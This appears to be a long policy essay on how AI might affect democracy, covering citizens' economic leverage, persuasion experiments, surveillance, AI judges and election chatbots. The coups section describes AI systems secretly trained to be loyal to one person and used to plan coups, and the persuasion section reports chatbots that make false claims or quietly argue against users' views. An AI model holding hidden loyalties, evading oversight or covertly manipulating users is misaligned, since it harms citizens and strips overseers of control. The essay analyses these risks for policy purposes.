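But China's government has needed educated workers too. It built schools and roads for them and let wages rise. In December 2022, it dropped its strict COVID rules soon after street protests. Yet it has never held competitive national elections. A government's need for workers evidently gives people some influence over it, but does not by itself make it democratic.

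### The argument from citizens' leverage

Lipset's wealth came with factories, cities and schools, all of which made ordinary people more useful to their rulers. AI could make a country rich without doing so. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, Kulveit and colleagues, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, all worry that people would then lose much of their power over governments. Their arguments differ in detail but share four steps:

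1. Rulers concede rights and services partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. AI and robots could do the work, generate the profits that governments tax, and replace soldiers and officials.
3. Rulers who no longer need people have less reason to make concessions, and it costs them less to take old ones back.
4. Growth from AI could therefore weaken democracy even while incomes rise.

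The first step has good historical support. Carvalho notes that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened production and their own safety. Kulveit and colleagues add that states which needed motivated armies and skilled workers had reason to extend political rights and pay for public education. But leverage was not the only reason states came to treat people better. Drago and Laine themselves also cite the spread of liberal ideas and the greater wealth available to help the poor. AI would increase that wealth, and liberal ideas might persist.

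The second step could take a long time. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich states still depend heavily on taxing people. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, labour would provide about 62% of the revenue from taxes on income, down from 75% without AI, assuming illustrative tax rates of 30% on labour income and 15% on capital income. A government that relied on workers for that much revenue could not safely ignore them, though it could if AI later took over nearly all the remaining work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, workers would keep much of their leverage.

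Amodei accepts the third step, at least as a serious danger. In January 2026 he wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy needs the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose this leverage. He worried that this was already starting to happen. His 2024 essay discusses the future of democracy and the end of paid work in separate sections and never connects them. Connecting them makes his sixth premise much weaker, because the AI that makes people healthier and richer may also make governments less dependent on them.

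No one has to plan this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more work to AI because rival states are doing so, because it is cheaper, and because AI systems don't resist orders or build up power of their own. People might still vote while elected politicians rely on AI to write laws and advise them on which to pass.

Redistribution could make the problem worse. Today a government depends on taxes from its citizens. If AI did most of the work and the government paid everybody a basic income, citizens would depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments. Capital accounts, which give people assets of their own, would reduce this risk, although a government can confiscate assets too.

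Carvalho describes a more extreme possibility. Today, a rich family that owns a car factory has to sell cars to pay for food, cleaners and cooks, and the state taxes these transactions. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots and have them grow its food. It would then need neither workers nor customers, and the state would find little to tax. Carvalho calls the collapse he describes a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be terrible. He thinks this mutual dependence could disappear even if AI became cheap and no company controlled it.

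### Are oil states a good comparison?

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most rely on oil revenue. Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty. They expect governments that rely on AI profits to have similar incentives.

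Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently such governments can behave. From 1995 to 2014, each earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog suggesting that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt spent more on their people. So a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them. But Oman did not become a democracy, and an automated police force might remove the fear of revolt that encouraged its ruler to be generous.

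Norway did much better. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. It had stable democratic institutions and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

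Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the harm appeared only after about 1980, once governments had taken control of oil profits from foreign companies. As in the dispute about income, a pattern that is clear when comparing countries is much harder to find when following each country over time. If that is a reason to doubt that wealth creates democracy, it is also a reason to doubt that oil harms it.

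AI could weaken citizens' leverage more than oil does. Oil replaces people only as a source of revenue, and Saudi Arabia still needs soldiers and officials. AI might replace them too, and it will not run out like an oil field. But oil states sell much of their oil abroad, whereas AI companies also need customers at home, at least at first. A government that let its people become poor would lose part of its tax base. Drago and Laine reply that companies could eventually trade mostly with each other and with the state. That may be possible, but it would require far more automation than any economy has had.

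### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

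A coup is risky even when each commander is unlikely to refuse orders. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If AI lets one commander direct the same force, the chance of obedience rises to 90%. Real commanders influence each other, so the difference could be smaller or larger, but a plot that needs fewer people is generally easier to carry out.

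*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to them before the army adopts it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or break into military computers. Secret loyalty is especially worrying because a government could buy such a system in good faith.

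Amodei has similar fears. In January 2026 he wrote that autocracies are limited by the need for people to carry out their orders, and that AI would remove this limit. He worries about democracies too, because a handful of people could operate a drone army without anybody else's cooperation. In June 2026 Amodei proposed several legal checks:

- autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers;
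- judges or a legal review panel might have access to an "off switch";
- developers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority;
- the law would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, ideally for the police as well as the army;
- anyone facing action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

The domestic ban, the most straightforward of these, would make the first armed drone over a protest clearly illegal, before a government had deployed thousands of them. But it would not remove the weapons a country keeps for use abroad, which a government could turn on its own people. An off switch helps only if the government cannot disconnect it, so judges would need technical control of it as well as the legal right to use it. Training the weapons to obey legitimate authority could work when an order is plainly unlawful,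 but it would be much harder in a disputed election, when two people claim to be president and each has some legal support.

### Can democracy outlast economic need?

People can keep political power after they stop working. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Even Carvalho, a pessimist, asks readers to consider the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension. People who cannot work because of severe disabilities have also gained legal rights in many democracies, which is hard to explain by economic leverage.

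These examples show that votes and moral beliefs can protect people as long as governments respect elections. They are weaker evidence about a society that needs almost nobody's work. Pensioners have working children, who expect to retire themselves and would probably object if the government stopped paying their parents, and who could also strike. If everybody lived like a pensioner, a government that cancelled an election would have much less to fear from a strike.

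Courts and widespread ownership could help to fill this gap. If most households owned shares in AI companies, a government that seized them would turn most of the country against it, including many soldiers and officials. But property rights depend on rulers obeying the courts, so ownership gives less protection once a government controls an automated army.

Drago and Laine agree that institutions and cultures have a lot of inertia, but they think economic incentives usually overcome it in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all the societies that adopted it towards hierarchy. That change took many generations, so it does not show that democracies would collapse within a decade of powerful AI. Democracy might last for some time after its economic support had gone, which would give people time to find other ways to protect it.

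Strengthening institutions first would be safer. The study of oil discoveries supports this, since the countries that were already fairly democratic did best. Governments could also watch for signs that people are losing leverage. Drago and Laine suggest looking at how much revenue comes from AI companies rather than workers, and Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

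Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when it found its first big oil field in 1969. Many of the richest democracies are at least that old now, though Amodei warns that some democracies' safeguards against using their armed forces and intelligence services at home are already eroding. None of these countries has had decades to work out who should control an automated army or own the profits from AI. Voters would have more power to settle those questions while governments still need their labour.

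## Persuasion, free information and surveillance

Amodei's sixth premise also relies on free information. He argues that repressive governments survive by keeping people from realising how many others are discontented, and that AI these governments cannot censor could break this control. He imagines a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović "in everyone's pocket". Popović helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and has written extensively about how to rob dictators of their power.

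Democratic governments would use their own AI to counter propaganda from autocracies. They might also offer information and AI services through channels that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor. Amodei doubts that democracies would need to spread propaganda themselves. He expects a long struggle, and concedes that the internet may have helped autocrats, although many people expected the opposite.

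### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Suppose 600 people in a town want the mayor gone, and each would join a protest if at least 300 others came. If each thinks hardly anyone else agrees, nobody goes. Suppose all 600 then read, in private, a poll that gives the true number. They may still stay at home, because nobody knows whether the others have read it. If someone reads the poll aloud to all 600 in the town square, each can see that the others have heard it, and a protest becomes much more likely.

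A chatbot that talks to each person privately is more like the secret poll than the square. To create common knowledge, it would have to convince its users that it had told many others the same thing, or put them in touch with one another, which is riskier because the police can join too.

Amodei's argument therefore needs several conditions to hold for the same people:

- they can reach the AI, or run it on their own devices;
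- the government cannot censor or alter its answers;
- they want to ask it about politics, and they trust what it tells them;
- using it does not get them arrested.

If each condition held for 70% of people, independently of the others, all four would hold for 24%. In the town, that is 144 of the 600, too few for the protest.

### Uncensored internet in Beijing

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an 18-month experiment between 2015 and 2017 with roughly 1,400 university students in Beijing. They gave about two-thirds of the students free tools for reaching blocked websites, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Without further encouragement, fewer than 5% of the students used the tools to read foreign news.

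For the first four months, the researchers also sent some students newsletters about foreign websites, and then quizzes with small cash prizes. These students' time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. They learned more about protests that the censors had hidden and became more pessimistic about the economy. Their trust in the government was 21% lower than that of students without such exposure.

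Free information weakened support for the government, as Amodei would predict, but only after somebody persuaded the students to look at it. The students seem to have underestimated the value of the censored information. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in a summary by the American Economic Association.

The news also spread slowly. If a student read about a censored event, a roommate who did not follow foreign news was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. If five students in a hundred learn of an event and each has three such roommates, only about two more will hear of it. Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship might survive even if many people got uncensored access. The students who read foreign news were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, so some people who lose faith in their government may leave instead of resisting it.

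A chatbot might get around the lack of demand for foreign news. Few students seek it out, but many want help with homework, and a chatbot could mention censored facts while helping them. Whether that would change their minds depends partly on how persuasive AI is in ordinary use.

### How persuasive AI is

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in December 2025. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues,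 2026) asked people to sign real petitions.

The table shows the immediate effect of a conversation. The election figures come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Opinions are measured on scales from 0 to 100.

| What the AI argued for | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump in 2024 | Over 2,300 Americans | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris; likely Harris voters moved 1.5 towards Trump |
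| Candidates in Canada and Poland in 2025 | 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles | Opponents moved about 10 points |
| A position on a political issue | 76,977 people in the UK | 9.4 points on average |
| A policy position, in competition with human experts | 4,055 people | 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who achieved 8.3 |
| Signing a petition | 14,779 people in the UK | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, in two experiments |

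These effects are large. By comparison, political advertising realistically shifts the vote by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Most of AI's persuasive power seems to come from the amount of information it provides. In the *Science* study, telling models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. In the contest with debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

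When models made more claims, they also tended to make more false ones. About 81% of the claims in the *Science* study were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to pack in information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. Lying probably did not make the models persuasive, since telling one to invent facts did not increase its effect. A chatbot may therefore lose little persuasiveness by being honest, but listeners are poor at rewarding honesty. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people thought they had been lied to.

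The *Science* study also weakens Amodei's hope that democracies could win an "information war" with superior AI. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024. An autocracy well behind in AI could therefore still produce effective propaganda.

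Most of the effect fades. About a third of the shift in the American election study remained after a month, as did 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

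The petition experiments are the most encouraging evidence for an AI Popović. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective way to change their minds but the least effective way to get them to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and a dissident movement mostly needs to mobilise people who already agree with it. But signing a petition in Britain takes a few minutes and carries no risk of prison, while someone deciding whether to face riot police has much stronger reasons to refuse.

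### When people are free to ignore it

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid to talk about a topic the researchers had chosen. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Many would rather not discuss politics, and those who enjoy it often have firm views already. Voters also hear from the other side, which can use AI too.

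Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

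Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the quiet version would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

The quiet version had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who received the argument in passing, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

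This is reassuring about companies that might secretly bias their chatbots, but discouraging for the homework helper that slips in censored facts. The Beijing students changed their views after months of reading whole articles, a much stronger treatment than an occasional sentence.

Open persuasion could still decide a close election. By the estimates above, a campaign that got 5% of voters into such a conversation just before the vote would gain about one percentage point, if its opponents didn't do the same. Reaching 5% would be hard. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

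The experiment was also limited to one issue and to changes in the chatbot's instructions. Training a model for persuasion might have had a larger effect. Participants could compare the chatbot with the news and with other AI systems. A dictatorship that controls all of these can repeat its message in all of them and doesn't have to worry that annoyed users will switch to a competitor.

### Face recognition and protest

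A government that can find its opponents before they organise doesn't have to persuade them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether face recognition helps Chinese authorities do this. They combined records of local unrest since the early 2010s with records of police purchases, and found that police bought more face recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

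It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because the places that buy most also have the most protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no government controls. Weather that usually led to more unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more face-recognition capacity. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests that police use of the technology was responsible.

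Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small step towards a state that needs fewer people to enforce its orders. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, the firms produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. These results contradict the idea that repression must hold back innovation, though Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

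Language models extend surveillance from faces to what people write. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to help develop and sell a tool for monitoring social media for protests in Western countries. The users claimed to pass the tool's findings to Chinese authorities. If that was true, a model built in a democracy was helping an autocracy watch its critics abroad.

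Surveillance systems can frighten people even if they make many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising protests. A system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people will produce about 9,000 correct names and 100,000 wrong ones. That list would be nearly useless to a fair court, but a secret police force could question everyone on it, and many people would become more careful about what they wrote.

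### Who controls the network, the models and the data

A repressive government usually controls the country's network. It licenses the phone companies and can order them to block a service or disconnect a whole region. Iran cut off most internet access during nationwide protests in January 2026. Long shutdowns hurt the economy, which gives dissidents some protection. Satellite connections avoid the phone companies, but they need equipment that police can find and confiscate. Amodei does not explain how his unblockable channel would work.

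The government also decides which models people can legally use. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A US government test later that year found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models. The testers worked for a rival government, which is a reason for some caution about the exact ratio, but anybody could check the refusals. Slanted or incomplete answers are harder to notice than refusals, especially for people who have never heard of the missing facts.

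Foreign models don't fill the gap, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered its chatbot in mainland China. Amodei wants democracies to keep advanced AI from hostile governments while getting it to the people who live under them, but a service open to millions of Chinese citizens would be hard to keep from Chinese officials.

A small open model that runs offline on a phone is probably the best option for dissidents. Nobody can block it once people have copied it, and it leaves no record with an internet company. Dissidents could use it to learn the history of protest movements or plan a strike. But they couldn't use it to get today's news or find out how many neighbours were discontented, and police could still find it by searching the phone.

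Users of online services also have to worry about their data. People tell chatbots a great deal about their lives and opinions. If the police can demand the company's records, asking a chatbot how to organise a protest creates evidence against the user.

An AI Popović could also advise the state. The skills it would use to help a movement win over wavering officials could help the secret police identify those officials. The state would generally have more computing power and far more data, including phone records and camera footage. Dissidents might gain more from good advice at first, since security services already employ professionals, but that advantage would shrink if the police could read the advice.

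The case for free information is therefore strongest in countries that are only partly closed. Serbia in 2000 had opposition parties, some independent media and an election that Milošević could lose. An AI adviser might have helped a great deal there. In China, people would first need a reason to look for one and a safe way to use it.

### Data brokers

Surveillance is also a problem in democracies. American police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company, but many apps collect similar data, and data brokers sell it. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei described how government agencies can buy such data and analyse it in bulk for domestic surveillance and law enforcement, a loophole he wants to close.

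The loophole existed before AI, but agencies used to lack the staff to exploit it fully. If an analyst needs two hours to study one person's data, covering 270 million American adults would take 270,000 analysts about a year. If AI could do the same work for 10 cents a person, the total cost would be $27 million. AI could also combine details that reveal little separately, such as a regular Thursday trip, a pharmacy purchase and a donation, to infer someone's illness or political views.

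Congress could close the loophole by requiring agencies to get a court order before buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Such a rule would still let police buy data about a suspect once they had convinced a judge. It would mainly stop them from buying everybody's data and then looking for suspects.

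A ban on purchases would not cover data that agencies already hold or can collect for free. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas, which did not depend on a data broker. To protect people in such cases, a law would have to restrict bulk analysis wherever the data came from. It would also have to cover government contractors, or an agency could buy their conclusions instead of the data.

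## AI in courts, public services and public deliberation

Amodei also wants AI to improve existing democracies. He suggests that it could help courts judge more impartially, help citizens find common ground, and act as an assistant that gets each person everything the law entitles them to. The assistant would explain benefits, taxes and official rules in plain terms. He thinks badly run services are a major cause of cynicism about government.

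None of this has to wait for powerful AI, and researchers and governments have already tried early versions of all three ideas.

### Models as judges

Laws often rely on vague standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which ordinary software can't apply and people apply with bias. Amodei hopes AI could apply them consistently. He would have it advise judges rather than replace them, and watch for rights violations by courts and police.

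Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. Versions of the appeal differed in whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction, and in whether the defendant was remorseful or had mocked the tribunal. The defendant's attitude was meant to be legally irrelevant. When the earlier ruling favoured conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did about 91% of the students but only 40% of the judges. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the 40% figure is very rough.

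A second experiment used a more ordinary case, a car accident in which the victim's pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, Nebraska had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, report that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

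This doesn't necessarily make GPT-5 the better judge. The law called for the cap in 46% of the human judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured woman. Half of the versions used a flexible legal standard, which may have given the judges more discretion than the experimenters assumed. Posner and Saran note that judges who depart from a rule to do justice may help the law develop and keep public support.

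Consistency is also different from fairness. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and all of them qualify. If human judges make random mistakes in 10% of cases, they turn down 100 people. If those people appeal to other judges with the same error rate, only 10 end up without the benefit. Now suppose an AI system misreads a rule that affects 100 of the applicants. If the same system hears their appeals, all 100 lose again. But once somebody discovers the mistake, one correction can fix it for everyone, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of judges.

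Models can have such systematic biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less swayed than people by a person's prestige, but more inclined to see victims as especially virtuous. Some models are also inconsistent. In a study that Posner and Saran cite, older models gave unstable answers to up to half of the legal questions, even though the wording stayed the same.

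### Reasons, appeals and suppliers

People who lose a case need to know why, partly so that they can appeal. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Human judges have the same problem. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy appeared to influence the judges, but none mentioned it in their written reasons. With a model, researchers can at least change one fact, run the case again and see whether the outcome changes.

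When a computer alone makes an important decision about someone, European Union data protection law generally gives that person a right to contest it and have a human review it. This protects people only if the reviewer checks carefully, and an official who sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one soon has little reason to do so. The EU's highest court recognised part of the problem in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Agencies could test how well officials check by adding cases with known errors to their work and counting how many they catch.

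Courts would depend on private companies as well. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges already use AI in some way. According to Lawfare, they generally have to choose between avoiding the best models, using them through personal accounts, and relying on whatever legal research companies include in their products. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects that private interests shape the models. A company could also update its model overnight and change how it interprets a law that the legislature has not amended. Courts could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version that outsiders can test, though they would then miss some improvements.

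### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Governments automated decisions about benefits long before they had chatbots, sometimes with terrible results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system spread the income evenly over 26 fortnights and assumed the person had earned A$1,000 in each, including those without work. It then calculated a debt, which the person had to disprove, often with payslips that were several years old. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

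The software did the division correctly, but the policy was at fault. Officials used a method the law did not allow, removed most of the human checks and put the burden of proof on the people they were accusing.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and both the technology and the policy were at fault. The authority chose which claims to investigate using a risk-scoring model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. It also demanded everything back for small mistakes. A family that had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of its own share of the childcare costs could owe the full €10,000. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the penalty would have been just as harsh.

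The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. An AI judge that followed those rulings perfectly would have kept issuing decisions that ruined families until someone intervened.

Better AI could prevent some of these errors. A modern model would easily flag that annual income doesn't show when somebody worked, but a government that wanted the savings could ignore the warning. Amodei's assistant might help more if it worked for the claimant, since it could explain which documents to send and whether the demand was lawful.

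### Pilots in 2025 and 2026

Newer projects also raise the question of whose interests an AI system serves. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, that would first help people look for work and find support. The project is close to what Amodei described, and it gives his company a government customer.

In the same month, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began a pilot in six states with nearly the opposite incentive. Companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and they earn a share of the money saved. A qualified clinician has to review each refusal, but the companies' incentive remains, so audits of wrongly refused treatment would be a better safeguard than relying on the clinician to reject the AI's recommendation.

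Other pilots have tested AI as an aid for officials. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Neither result shows whether more people received what the law entitled them to, which is the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

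### Voting information

Questions about how to vote are a good test for such an assistant because the correct answers are public. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ across states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so somebody given an answer for the wrong place can lose their vote.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November 2026 US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were inaccurate or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth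 of ChatGPT's. If each tool supplied an equal share of the answers, the error rate for the other four averaged about 7%.

NPR reported the companies' replies in November. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

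Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that Google's and Meta's consumer chatbots gave safe stock answers where the developer versions had given inaccurate ones. But Anthropic said then that its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first, so it has had more than two years to protect people who use Claude through other companies' products.

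Anthropic had reported before the election that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms, but searching does not guarantee a correct answer. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots and found frequent errors, often because the chatbots relied on inaccurate websites that also seemed partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these did not prevent significant errors.

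Error rates depend a lot on what researchers count as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems with 29% of answers to general questions in English, but more than half of those answers were merely incomplete or unclear. About 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. In one case, Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Most voters who don't use a chatbot won't spend an afternoon with an election official instead. Yamil Velez, who led the eight-week persuasion experiment described earlier, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He would still prefer that the tools use a verified database. The University of Maryland is testing VIOLETS, an election assistant with deliberately limited information, partly to see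 how it handles questions it shouldn't answer. An assistant that refers voters to the election office when its answer is uncertain would be safer than a general chatbot, though less impressive.

An assistant meant to secure equal treatment also has to work for people who struggle with official English. In the October test, the tools failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

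### How the Habermas Machine works

Amodei's remaining proposal is to help citizens find common ground. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used two language models, one to write statements and another to predict what each person would think of them. A round took about 15 minutes:

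1. About five people privately wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafted many possible group statements. The second predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election chose which to show the group.
3. The participants ranked these statements, and the system returned the winner to them.
4. Each person privately criticised the winning statement. The system used the criticisms, along with the original opinions, to write revised versions.
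5. The participants ranked the new versions and finally chose between the best original statement and the best revision.

Many of the drafts are similar, and the Habermas Machine used a voting rule that keeps them from splitting the vote. Suppose five people each vote for one draft. Three prefer any of three nearly identical compromises, and two prefer a different statement. The compromises could get one vote each and lose to the other statement's two, even though most of the group prefers any of them.

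The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one test with 75 groups, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with a financial incentive, not professionals, so the test doesn't show that the AI outperforms an experienced mediator.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves that lead by 40 points, so the average effect was like one person switching in every five groups. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. Views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation process may matter more than the AI.

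The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements, rising to 36% after the criticisms. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people then gave similar results. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system could not check facts, so people could agree on a statement that was wrong.

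### From agreement to decisions

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that attracts mostly people who like AI would not represent the public. More encouragingly, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation in early 2025, and AI helped sort their roughly 4,000 ideas. Far more people took part than a town meeting can hold, though they were volunteers and mostly voted on short proposals.

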